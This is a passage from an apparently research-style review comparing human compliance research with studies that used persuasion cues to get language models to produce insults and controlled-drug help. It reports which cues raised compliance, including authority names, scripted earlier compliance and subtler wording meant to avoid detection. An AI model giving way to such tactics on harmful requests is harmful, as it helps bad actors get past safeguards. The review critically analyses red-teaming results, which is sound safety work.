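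The strength of these tactics depends partly on the cause the request serves. Dillard and colleagues found that foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face both need a prosocial topic to work. They can help someone collecting for a hospital but would do little for someone selling magazines. Tests on models mostly use requests that aren't prosocial, such as asking for an insult. If the human pattern held, the two tactics would have almost no effect on these requests, and a model that responded strongly would be departing from the human pattern rather than showing a stronger version of it.

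Delay weakens door-in-the-face, but Dillard and colleagues found no overall relationship between delay and how well foot-in-the-door works. Who makes the second request also matters. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied both the delay and the requester. When the same person made the larger request straight after the first, people agreed less often than a control group that heard only the larger request. A likely reason is that people who have just done a favour feel entitled to refuse the next one.

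In a conversation with a language model, the same user makes both requests within minutes. These conditions are close to ideal for door-in-the-face and close to the worst for foot-in-the-door. The human effect to compare with a model's foot-in-the-door effect in a single conversation may therefore be well below .17, and possibly negative.

Burger and Caputo describe two experiments in which the low-ball effect weakened or vanished when a different person announced the higher price. In two others, fewer people accepted the worse terms if the requester had interrupted them before they could say yes aloud. The effect also depends on the size of the increase. In a fundraising study, 26.3% of people gave $2 to a cancer charity when asked directly. Starting at $1.50 and moving up to $2 raised this to 40.5%, but starting at 50 cents cut it to 10.8%. Across the five studies Burger and Caputo found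 in which the request grew by half or more, slightly fewer people agreed after a low-ball than after a plain request (27.6% against 35.5%), though the difference could be due to chance.

Dillard and colleagues found that the foot-in-the-door effect depended on whether the requester offered an incentive with the first request. The usual explanation of the tactic is self-perception, the theory that people infer what they are like from what they have done. Someone who helps for nothing can conclude that they are helpful, while someone who was paid can attribute their help to the payment. But the theory also predicts that a more demanding first favour should work better, and Dillard and colleagues found no sign of that.

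Both recent meta-analyses of door-in-the-face found larger effects on promises when fewer people in the control group agreed. Models often refuse the requests used to test them, so the right human effect to compare them with may be somewhat larger than the average of .14. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* also found that the tactic works better on students, who made up the sample in both the original experiment and the replication.

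The gap between promises and acts is harder to apply to language models. A person who agrees to volunteer on Saturday has several days to forget or change their mind. There is a hint in the human data that this delay matters: for behaviour, door-in-the-face worked better with requests for money, which people can hand over on the spot, than with requests to volunteer. When a language model agrees to insult someone, the insult is usually in the same reply, which is a reason to compare its agreement with .08, the figure for human acts, rather than .14, the figure for promises. But part of the reason people fail to follow through is that the act takes an afternoon or some money, and the model gives up neither. It seems reasonable to treat .08 and .14 as a range.

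### Requests that people ought to refuse

Sequential-request research on people provides almost no evidence about objectionable requests, which most tests on models use, and getting ethics approval for such an experiment on people would be difficult.

The closest evidence comes from Ferguson and colleagues, who reviewed experiments on whether one moral or immoral act leads to another, as well as experiments on foot-in-the-door. In 132 effects from 14,443 people who had first done, recalled or imagined something bad, they found no reliable tendency to do more of it under any conditions. If anything, people made amends and did more good when given the chance (g = 0.27). This is evidence against the intuitive idea that a small wrong leads people to a larger one, but it is weak evidence about compliance, because recalling a past misdeed is very different from agreeing to commit one when asked.

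They also found that people who had first done something good were more likely to do something bad afterwards (g = 0.25), as if they had earned it. But a multi-site replication of the best-known experiment found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original, and a reanalysis of earlier meta-analyses suggested that the true average effect might be zero.

The main evidence on how people respond to harmful requests from another person is Stanley Milgram's work at Yale in the early 1960s. A man in a lab coat told volunteers to give another participant electric shocks for wrong answers, increasing the shock by 15 volts each time. The shocks were fake and the other participant was an actor. In the first published experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts.

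Two of Milgram's many variations provide a rough baseline. When volunteers could choose the shock level themselves, one of 40 went to the maximum. In the other, the experimenter left the room and an apparently ordinary participant suggested raising the voltage after each mistake. Four of 20 volunteers (20%) went to the maximum. The standard 65% is a lift of 45 points over that, with an odds ratio of about 7. Because the groups were so small, the interval for the lift is wide, at roughly 22 to 68 points.

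For comparison, naming a famous AI developer instead of an unknown man raised GPT-4o mini's compliance with the insult request by 40 percentage points. The best-known human experiment on authority and harm therefore found an effect at least as large as the one that made the model look unusually suggestible. Comparing the model with the average effect of .15 from charity requests would have made it look much more suggestible than people.

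The comparison has serious problems, though. The two versions of Milgram's experiment differed in the status of the person giving instructions, but also in that the ordinary man was making up a rule nobody had authorised. Milgram's experiment also tested obedience rather than compliance, because the experimenter was a superior who gave orders and answered objections with lines such as "You have no other choice, you must go on." The shocks rose in thirty small steps, so the effect of authority is mixed with that of foot-in-the-door.

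Later work suggests that high obedience like Milgram's 65% is repeatable but varies with the situation. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of his conditions, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock. The rate depended on, among other things, how directive and legitimate the experimenter was and how close the volunteer was to the victim. In 2009, Jerry Burger repeated a shortened version of the experiment that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. He found that 70% of his volunteers were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's.

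Some volunteers also doubted that the shocks were real. Perry and colleagues (2020) examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant and found that, in 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed the victim was in pain gave lower shocks on average than those who doubted it. The headline rate therefore overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone when told to.

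Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) tested obedience in hospitals. A stranger telephoned nurses on duty, said he was a doctor, and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose marked on a drug's bottle. The drug was a placebo. Hospital rules barred orders by telephone, but 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

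This experiment resembles the model experiments in that the caller couldn't enforce anything on the spot, and his authority rested only on what he said. But no nurse got the same call from someone without a title, so the experiment gives a compliance rate without showing how much the title raised it. The rate also depends on the conditions. When Rank and Jacobson (1977) used a drug that the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues as usual, only 2 of 18 were prepared to give the overdose. Many nurses in the original experiment probably complied because they couldn't tell how dangerous the order was.

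Phishing experiments are the largest source of data on people who do something they should have refused, and unlike Hofling's study, they often vary the persuasion cue. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic and colleagues emailed students at Indiana University a link to a site that asked for their university password. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72% entered it, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger at the same university. The difference is 56 percentage points and the odds ratio is about 13, far above any average in the compliance literature.

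However, a friend's name is both a cue for liking and evidence that a message is not a fraud. Other phishing experiments have used weaker cues and found smaller effects. Wright and colleagues (2014) sent more than 2,600 people messages that used different influence techniques, and those that relied on an invented shared history worked comparatively poorly. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) examined simulated phishing emails sent to about 62,000 employees and found more clicks when the email contained signs of authority.

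Unlike Milgram's and Hofling's experiments, these test each message on many people who don't know they are being studied. They can measure how much each cue lowers people's caution, but not whether it makes people willing to do something they recognise as wrong. A student who types in a password believes that the site is genuine. When a model insults a user after the user mentions a famous name, the objectionable request is stated openly and the name does nothing to disguise it.

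## The seven principles of influence tested on models

Two experiments by the Wharton group are the main evidence on how Cialdini's principles affect language models. Their overall results were well above the human averages in 2025 and close to them in 2026. These results depend heavily on the wording of the prompts, including the control prompts.

### GPT-4o mini in 2025

In 2025, Meincke and colleagues tested the seven principles on GPT-4o mini with two requests, one for an insult and one for help making a regulated drug. GPT-4o mini also graded each reply as a yes or a no.

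Compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0% overall, but the effect varied widely by principle. The table gives the insult results for every principle except commitment, which the group tested as a foot-in-the-door request.

| Principle | What the user says in the control, and with the cue | Control | With cue | Lift | Odds ratio | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | The model has unlimited time to help, or 60 seconds | 13.2% | 85.1% | 71.9 | 38 | .72 |
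| Unity | The user feels misunderstood, or feels that the model is family | 2.1% | 46.5% | 44.4 | 41 | .52 |
| Authority | An unknown man vouches for the request, or a famous AI developer does | 31.9% | 72.4% | 40.5 | 5.6 | .41 |
| Liking | Humans are impressive, or the model is | 28.3% | 49.6% | 21.3 | 2.5 | .22 |
| Reciprocity | The user spent a little time helping the model, or all their time | 12.2% | 22.5% | 10.3 | 2.1 | .14 |
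| Social proof | 8% of other models complied, or 92% did | 90.4% | 95.8% | 5.4 | 2.4 | .11 |

The principles ranked differently for the drug request. The famous developer's name raised compliance from 4.7% to 95.2%, an odds ratio of about 400. Scarcity had the second-largest effect, raising compliance by 29 points. Praise made no difference, because GPT-4o mini already answered the control prompt 99.9% of the time.

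Averaged over the two requests, appealing to authority raised the model's compliance from about 18% to 84%, making it more than four times as likely to comply. On their website, Meincke and colleagues describe the model as "65% more likely" to comply, but the 65 is the increase in percentage points.

The group's wider check covered more insults and drugs in 70,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 22.2% to 50.6% (r just under .30), and commitment was again the most reliable principle.

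A pilot on GPT-4o, a larger model of the same generation, showed a much weaker effect. It paired requests for four insults and three drugs with each of the seven principles, making 49 combinations. GPT-4o always complied with the control prompt in 12 combinations and never complied with either version in 10. Meincke and colleagues dropped these 22 and found that compliance rose from 23% to 33% in the remaining 27 (r ≈ .115). None of the dropped combinations could have added to the increase, so the average increase across all 49 was at most about six percentage points.

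Nearly all of GPT-4o's increase came from the insult requests. The regression coefficients in the paper's supplement imply that compliance rose from about 1% to 16% for insult requests, but only from about 67% to 69% for drug requests. The same setup raised GPT-4o mini's compliance by tens of percentage points but had little effect on the larger GPT-4o, which suggests that the strong response was partly specific to one small model.

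### Three newer models in 2026

The 2026 experiment fixed several weaknesses of the first. Jordan describes it as preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before they collected the data. Meincke and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reasoned before answering, though none was its maker's largest model.

This time the group based the requests on the US government's lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals instead of picking them by hand. They sorted the substances by pharmacological category and drew one borderline substance from each of six categories.

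The study graded replies on a three-level scale, where a partial answer named some of what was needed but left out key details such as quantities. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes the 35.3% control rate as compliance "in some capacity", so the headline figures evidently count partial answers as compliance. They are therefore higher than the share of replies that gave complete instructions.

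Dolan also reports that human raters checked a random sample of 70 conversations. That is about five for each combination of principle and prompt version, far too few to show whether the grader made different errors when a cue was present.

Compliance rose by 16 points overall. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant. With 3,000 conversations in each group, an increase of two or three points is normally significant, so the other two increases were probably close to zero.

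The 21 results are not fully independent, because all three models received the same seven prompt pairs. If the cues had no consistent effect, all 21 results would be positive about once in two million tries if they were independent, and once in 128 if each pair moved all three models in the same direction. Even the 1-in-128 figure is reasonable evidence that the cues tend to raise compliance.

The next table gives results for the same six principles, averaged over the three models and six substances. The published percentages are whole numbers, so each lift could be off by up to one percentage point.

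| Principle | Control | With cue | Lift | Odds ratio | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 | .23 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 | .20 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 | .11 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 | .09 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 | .08 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 | .08 |

Scarcity had the largest effect on the insult request in 2025 but ranks fourth here, while social proof moved from last to second. Commitment raised compliance by 36 points and accounts for much of the overall result. Without it, compliance rises 12 points, from about 34% to 46% (r = .13).

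Some individual effects are much larger than these averages. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes a unity prompt in which the requester is presented as either a woman the model has never seen before or its sister. For one substance, changing the requester from stranger to sister raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, an odds ratio of about 30. A developer would want to fix that regardless of the average. The article also says persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance overall, but this is a slight exaggeration because the pooled odds ratio is 1.9.

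### Why the effect shrank

The lift in compliance fell from 39 points in 2025 to 16 in 2026. Meincke and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the earlier model was smaller and didn't reason before answering, and because a request for an insult is easier to grant than one involving a controlled substance.

The 2025 data don't support the part about the insult. With the control prompts, GPT-4o mini complied with the drug request more often than the insult request (38.5% against 28.1%), and the persuasion prompts raised compliance by almost the same amount, 38 points for the drug and 39 for the insult. The 2026 substances may still have been harder requests than the 2025 drug.

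The GPT-4o pilot also makes it doubtful that reasoning explains most of the decline, because GPT-4o doesn't reason before it answers either, and its lift was already down to 10 points. Comparing the two studies can't show how much reasoning contributes, because the group also changed the models, the requests, the grading scale and the wording of every cue in the tables. Testing one model with its reasoning switched on and then off would show this.

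### The "order of magnitude" claim

The 2025 paper says its effects were an order of magnitude larger than typical ones. It cites *Effect Size Magnification*, a 2024 article by Gandhi, Manning and Duckworth about the tendency to overrate whichever variable one is thinking about. But the paper doesn't give a figure for a typical effect or specify a measure, and whether the claim holds depends on the measure.

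The tenfold comparison doesn't hold on the r scale. The 2025 average was .39, so a typical effect would have to be about .04 for the 2025 effect to be ten times as large. Funder and Ozer (2019, *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*) suggest treating an r of .05 as very small, .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large. By their standard the 2025 effect is large, but it is only about twice a medium effect and four times a small one. The human averages for sequential requests mostly lie between .08 and .21, so the 2025 effect is roughly two to five times as large.

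The result is similar when measured in odds ratios. The pooled odds ratio was 5.2 for GPT-4o mini, while the human average for door-in-the-face in O'Keefe and Hale's meta-analysis was 1.46. On a logarithmic scale, the model's effect is a little over four times as large.

The statement is nearly true for the share of variance explained, which is the square of r and appears in the paper's regression tables. The cues explained 15% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's compliance, while a human tactic with an r of .13 explains about 1.7%, roughly a ninth as much. This may be the comparison the group had in mind. But squaring exaggerates the gap between the two effects, since the r for the cues is .39, three times the human tactic's .13.

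The 2026 average is about .16, close to the human averages for foot-in-the-door (.17) and for promises after door-in-the-face (.14). On this evidence, GPT-4o mini responds much more strongly than people do, but the models tested since do not.

The comparison with people is approximate because the human averages come from sequential requests, and the group tested only one of the seven principles, commitment, in that form. Low variation between runs of the same model also inflates the models' r, while pooling models and substances with different baselines reduces it.

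### Simply asking

The matched control prompts isolate each cue, but they aren't neutral. The control for commitment is the request by itself, so comparing it with the other control prompts shows the effect of their preambles.

When the user simply asked for the insult, GPT-4o mini complied 18.8% of the time. The unity control, in which the user first complains of being misunderstood, lowered this to 2.1%. The social-proof control raised it to 90.4%, even though it told the model that only 8% of other models had complied. Compliance under the two controls differed by 88 percentage points, more than any increase in the 2025 table.

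The principles therefore rank differently when lift is measured from the bare request. Social proof goes from the smallest lift (5 points) to the largest (77), and reciprocity drops from 10 points to 4.

The consequences are greater for the 2026 experiment. The newer models complied with the bare request 47% of the time, and four of the six persuasive prompts did worse than that:

- unity, at 45%
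- authority, at 35%
- reciprocity, at 31%
- liking, at 26%

Only scarcity (63%) and social proof (76%) did better. The six averaged 46%, so someone who wanted a forbidden answer would, on average, have gained nothing by using one of these prompts instead of just asking.

The scene-setting is a likely reason. In the published examples for authority and unity, both versions of the prompt cast the model as a student and have someone approach it with the request. Models may treat such a story as a sign that the user is trying to get around their rules. If so, the cue only restores some of the compliance that the story removed. Similarly, Jordan found that opening with an ordinary question on the same topic as the request lowered compliance on all nine models, including the three that the Wharton group tested. Jordan therefore measures door-in-the-face against the bare request.

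In 2025, the preambles had made GPT-4o mini more likely to comply. The control prompts for the six principles averaged 37% compliance across the two requests, compared with 10% for the bare requests. Much of the model's compliance therefore came from the surrounding text rather than the principle being tested.

The published lifts are the right measure of whether a model responds to a social cue, since the cue is the main thing that changes within each pair, but they are a poor guide to how much a malicious user would gain. Meincke and colleagues warn that well-known persuasion tactics raise compliance and take no expertise to use. Their 2026 data support this for commitment, social proof and scarcity, but not for the other four principles as the group worded them.

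### Cues that carry information

Some of the cues also give the model information about who is asking or why. If a leading AI developer says that a model will help with something, that is some evidence that the request is acceptable, though the model can't check that he said it. The 2026 social-proof prompt adds that students commonly look for different ways of making the substance, which makes an educational purpose more plausible. A pharmacist might answer a colleague's question but refuse the same question from a stranger, and few people would call that being susceptible to social pressure.

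Other cues, such as praise for the model's clear explanations or an approaching restart, have no bearing on whether an answer is safe. In the reciprocity pair, the user supplies notes on a related substance, which are photographed in the control and handwritten in the other version.

In the 2026 results, the three largest lifts came from unity, social proof and authority, the principles whose cues give information about the requester or the purpose. These lifts average 17 points, compared with about 8 for scarcity, liking and reciprocity. Some of the models' apparent suggestibility may therefore be a reasonable use of context, or at least an attempt at it. The evidence for this is weak, because each principle has a single wording and the 2025 insult results don't fit the pattern. In those results, a time limit had the largest effect, although it gave GPT-4o mini no reason to think the insult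 more acceptable.

A prompt pair can also fail to isolate the principle it tests. The 2026 authority prompt names a famous scientist who died in the 1930s, so the name may increase compliance partly by making it obvious that the scene is fiction. In both studies, the reciprocity control prompts already include a favour, though a smaller one than in the treatment prompts, so the measured lifts probably underestimate the effect of a favour.

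The effect of social proof on a model may depend on whose behaviour the user cites. In Dolan, Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro say that a model is more likely to do something if the user cites a survey of people in favour of it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. They give no figures. But the 2025 social-proof cue was about other language models, and it raised GPT-4o mini's compliance, more for the drug request than for the insult. The results may differ because newer models respond differently or because the cues were worded differently.

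### When a model notices the tactic

The newer models sometimes identified a tactic in their written reasoning. In the liking condition, one wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance plummets when a model detects a tactic, much as people rebel against obvious attempts to influence them. To avoid detection, the researchers made their cues subtler, for example by hiding the time pressure among routine details.

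None of the 21 published combinations shows a drop in compliance, so the wordings that caused one presumably didn't reach the main experiment. If so, the 16-point lift comes from cues that the researchers had already refined on similar models. An untrained user's clumsy flattery might raise compliance less, or make a refusal more likely. Preregistration doesn't remove this selection, because the researchers choose their prompts before they fix the plan for the main experiment.

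Psychologists also refine their scripts before an experiment, so the human averages have some of the same bias. The parallel with human resistance is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' description. Measuring it would require testing an obvious and a subtle version of each cue on the same models.

Meincke and colleagues warn against using either study to rank the principles. In the supplement to the 2025 paper, they explain that they adjusted the prompts separately for each principle to avoid floor and ceiling effects, so the effect sizes partly reflect those adjustments. They also tested only English prompts and note that small changes in phrasing might alter the results. Determining whether unity influences models more than liking does would require testing many independently written prompt pairs for each principle.

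## Asking for something small first

Of the compliance tactics tried on language models, asking for something small first (foot-in-the-door) shows the clearest sign of working better on models than on people. In 2025 it got GPT-4o mini to comply every time, and in 2026 its effect on three newer models was about twice the human average. But the version used on models differs from the one used on people in ways that probably make it stronger, and researchers disagree about whether it works on both for the same reason.

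### The Wharton results

In 2025, Meincke and colleagues tested Cialdini's commitment principle by having the user ask GPT-4o mini for something easier before making the target request. Asking for a gentler insult first raised compliance with the insult request from 18.8% to 100%. Asking for help making a harmless substance first raised compliance with the drug request from 0.7% to 100%. The correlations are .83 and .99, far above any human average.

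The newer models were harder to persuade. In 2026, Meincke and colleagues had the user ask first about a related substance that the models would discuss, then about the target substance. Compliance rose from 47% to 83%, pooled over the three models. The odds ratio was 5.5 and r was .38, compared with average r values of .17 and .21 for foot-in-the-door in people.

Jordan reports separately that GPT-5 mini's compliance rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. The three models had equal numbers of conversations, so compliance for the other two must have risen from about 54% to 92% on average. At least two of the three therefore responded strongly. Jordan also cites adversarial tests in which step-by-step escalation succeeded in 84% to 94% of attempts on average, though the people who designed those attacks were aiming for the highest rate possible.

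The effect could be larger in language models (.38) than the human average (.17) because runs of a model vary less than people do. From a baseline of 47%, the human average would raise compliance to about 64%, an odds ratio of 2.0, compared with 5.5 for the models. In the threshold model, an equal push would produce both odds ratios if runs of a language model varied about 40% as much as people do. That much variation is plausible, so the models' larger response doesn't necessarily mean that they are more sensitive to the tactic.

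However, a comparison of two tactics suggests that GPT-5 mini is unusually susceptible to foot-in-the-door itself. In people, foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face have nearly equal average effects. On GPT-5 mini, foot-in-the-door raised compliance by 33 percentage points, while door-in-the-face raised it by about 5, which was not distinguishable from zero. Low noise would have inflated both effects. This is only weak evidence, because the two experiments used different requests.

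Commitment's lead over the other principles is also smaller than it looks, because only commitment was compared with the bare request. Against that same baseline, social proof raised compliance by 29 points and commitment by 36.

### What changes when the target is a model

In the model experiments, the same user makes the second request as soon as the first exchange ends. Chartrand and colleagues found that under those conditions the tactic makes people less likely to agree to the second request. If that result is typical, the models distort the human response rather than amplify it.

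The model can also see its exact first answer, and the two requests are much more alike than they usually are in experiments on people. In the 2026 study, only the name of the substance changed between them. Similarity helps with people too, but Freedman and Fraser's second experiment shows that much of the effect remains without it. About 47% of residents who had earlier signed a petition about keeping California beautiful accepted the "Drive Carefully" sign, compared with 16.7% of those asked directly, though the petition differed from the sign in both topic and task. Starting with a small sign about safe driving raised acceptance to 76.0%.

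The model may also never have done the first favour. Jordan describes the earlier compliance in the 2026 experiment as scripted. If so, the experimenters wrote the model's first yes into the conversation, and it never had the chance to refuse. To do the same with people, experimenters would have to convince them that they had done a favour and forgotten it.

### Consistency or continuation

The usual explanation of foot-in-the-door in people is self-perception. Having done one favour, they see themselves as helpful, and refusing the next request would clash with that. This theory doesn't require them to feel uncomfortable, whereas cognitive dissonance theory holds that people feel distress when their actions contradict their beliefs, and change one or the other to relieve it. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, a paper on how avatars influence the people who use them,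 psychologists now think that self-perception fits cases where people's attitudes are vague and dissonance fits cases of clear contradiction. In both theories, it matters that the first act was the person's own, and usually that they chose it freely.

The rival explanation is that models continue a pattern in the text. The input contains a question, a full answer, and then a second question in almost the same words. In human writing, someone who has answered the first of two similar questions usually answers the second. A model trained to predict such writing will therefore be more likely to start an answer and less likely to start a refusal. Jordan cites research suggesting that safety behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, in which case a small change in the opening words would decide whether the model refuses.

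The continuation explanation could work even if the model doesn't represent itself as helpful or distinguish its own words from anyone else's. It predicts that the resemblance between the two requests matters a great deal. Jordan's finding that an ordinary factual question on the same topic lowers compliance is consistent with this, because answering a factual question sets no precedent for answering a sensitive one. It also counts against the idea that any friendly opening makes the user look more trustworthy.

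### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The best-known test of the consistency explanation on a model borrows a procedure from dissonance research, in which psychologists ask people to write an essay against their own opinion and then measure the opinion again. This isn't a compliance tactic, because it measures an attitude rather than whether someone agrees to a request. But it tests the assumption that the consistency explanation depends on, which is that having done something changes what one does next.

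In the first study of *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 50 favourable essays about Vladimir Putin, 50 critical ones and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. After each essay, they introduced the next task as unrelated, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked for its true view of Putin on four seven-point scales. Its ratings were 2.2 standard deviations higher after a favourable essay than after a control essay, and 1.8 lower after a critical one.

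Their second study, with 900 essays, varied whether GPT-4o seemed to have a choice. In half the runs they ordered it to write a particular kind of essay. In the other half they said it could choose freely, but added that one kind would help them more because they already had plenty of the other. Ratings after favourable and critical essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations when the model was ordered and by 4.2 when it seemed to have a choice.

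Lehr and colleagues say that experiments on people don't produce effects this large. Part of the reason is again that a single model's answers vary little. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o had an apparent choice of which essay to write, it rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after a favourable essay than after a critical one, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 1.5-point shift would be a d of 1.0. That would still be large for an essay of about 600 words, but it is a quarter of the reported figure. The effect also appeared in replications about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, so it isn't specific to Putin.

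The effect of choice is more useful than the overall effect size for deciding between the explanations. Lehr and colleagues considered the continuation account, which they call the "context window effect", in which favourable text in the model's input may make further favourable text more likely. They argue that this effect wouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice. They also checked whether free choice had led to more persuasive essays. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate 600 of the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings left the choice effect about the same size.

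However, essays that GPT-4o wrote under orders still moved the ratings, compared with the control essays, about three quarters as far as essays it had ostensibly chosen to write. This was true in both directions. The classic theory predicts that people who write under orders will hardly change their views, because they can attribute the essay to the order.

It is also uncertain whether people show the choice effect. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis and colleagues repeated the essay procedure with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote against their own opinion shifted their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay, but appearing to have the freedom to refuse made no significant difference. GPT-4o therefore fit the textbook account of dissonance better than the participants in the largest test of that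 account did. One possible reason is that its training data include many descriptions of the classic experiments, and Lehr and colleagues used instructions typical of them.

### The objection, and the reply

In their letter to the journal, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) made two objections. The first is that the context window can't be an alternative explanation to consistency, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context window. An explanation must account for why this particular wording had this particular effect. The second is that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt often alter a model's output, and they see no evidence that the words about free choice are different.

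Cummins and colleagues tested their other objection by repeating the first Putin study three times, with the user supplying the essay instead of the model in some runs. If GPT-4o was justifying its own act, an essay by someone else shouldn't move its ratings in the same way. The three repeats used the chat interface, then the programming interface, and finally a single block of text that labelled the essay as written by either the model or the user. Ratings of Putin moved in the direction of the essay in every condition.

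This is good evidence that much of the original shift had nothing to do with authorship, and it is consistent with the large effect of essays written under orders. It doesn't explain why the shift was larger with free choice, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, which didn't vary choice. The effect appeared in every condition, but it could still be larger when the model is the author.

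In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues wrote that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and had explicitly said that their results don't indicate sentience. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence.

The dispute is partly about wording. Both sides accept that GPT-4o predicts text and that the essay changes its predictions. They disagree about whether it matters that GPT-4o wrote the essay itself, a question other researchers have since tested on more models.

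### Whether the earlier answer has to be the model's own

The cleanest evidence that ownership matters comes from factual questions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when they replaced that answer with "xx".

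Kumaran and colleagues then told the model that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The model switched away from the first answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The answer was just as visible as before, so a tendency to repeat whatever is in the context can't explain why the results differed.

They also ruled out the possibility that the model was simply copying its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even and, in some runs, replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers. It was evidently still working on the question while giving its earlier answer extra weight.

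*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) found a similar effect in moral judgments, but much less of it in newer models. Wang and Koch gave eight models dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale, then presented a position the model had not favoured as its own, the user's or another AI's. They counted the model as committed if it then gave the planted position a higher probability than its original favourite.

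GPT-4o committed to the planted position in 91% of trials when researchers presented it as the model's own earlier answer, 44% when they attributed it to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. In a follow-up on 20 of the dilemmas, removing the word "your" from the sentence about the previous answer cut GPT-4o's commitment rate from 80.6% to 13.3%. GPT-5.4's commitment rate differed by only 5 percentage points between its own supposed answer and another AI's, and the widest such gap among the five newer models was 27 points.

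GPT-4o also wrote the essays about Putin, so the strongest evidence for humanlike consistency comes from a model that responds unusually strongly to its own supposed history. The essay result may be much weaker in current models, but the Wharton group's commitment effect was still large in 2026. If sensitivity to ownership has declined while foot-in-the-door remains strong, ownership probably isn't the main reason foot-in-the-door works, although nobody has measured both on the same models with the same requests.

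Cummins and colleagues found that who wrote the earlier text made little difference to its influence, while Kumaran and colleagues found that its influence depended entirely on authorship. The length of the text may explain the different results. An essay contains hundreds of words of praise or criticism, which can influence a model whoever wrote them. A one-letter answer conveys almost nothing except that someone gave it, so its influence has to depend heavily on who that was. The first reply in the Wharton experiments was a full answer to a technical question, which makes it more like the essay.

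An earlier yes can make a language model less likely to say yes again. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted either "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to one question and measured the effect on its answer to a different question about the same thing. In three base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned, an earlier yes usually made the next yes more likely. In 15 of 19 instruction-tuned models, it more often made the next yes less likely.

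Some of these reversals are logical, since a model that has called chess a sport has a reason to deny that chess is mainly a hobby. But logic can't explain why the answers of one version of Qwen3, a small open model from Alibaba, changed so much with its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). An earlier yes raised the chance of another yes in 12% of question pairs when the model was instructed to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant. Armstrong studied short opinions rather than requests that a model might refuse, so this doesn't contradict the Wharton results. It does mean that foot-in-the-door could work on one model or under one system prompt and fail, or backfire, with another.

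### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The Wharton experiments compared the two-step sequence only with the bare request, so they can't show which feature of the first exchange matters. An experimenter could keep the target request fixed and change one feature at a time:

| Change to the first exchange | Lift if consistency is responsible | Lift if continuation is responsible |
|---|---|---|
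| Attribute the same answer to another model | Mostly disappears | Stays about the same |
| Use a first request on a different subject | Partly remains, as in people | Mostly disappears |
| Stop at a promise to help, without the answer itself | Partly remains | Mostly disappears |
| Order the model to answer instead of asking it | Shrinks | Stays about the same |

The last change would need several wordings, because an order and a polite request differ in more than the freedom they offer. Every version would also need a comparison with an unrelated, harmless exchange, to measure the effect of having any earlier turn.

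A more basic limit of the attribution test is that a positive result wouldn't establish that the model has anything like a view of itself. Human writing is full of people who stick to what they have said, so a model could learn that a speaker's next answer tends to match that speaker's last one. It would then respond more to its own earlier words than to another model's, but it would still be continuing a pattern. The test can rule out the simpler kind of continuation, in which the source of the text makes no difference.

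Armstrong found that the effect of an earlier yes or no depends on a single direction in a model's internal activity, meaning a particular pattern across the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Removing that direction eliminated at least 83% of the effect in all 22 models, while removing a random direction left most of it in place. Researchers could also try this on an open model during a foot-in-the-door request. If compliance fell back towards the baseline, the tactic would depend on the same internal record of having said yes. If the increase in compliance remained, the content of the first answer would be the more likely cause.

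## Asking for too much first

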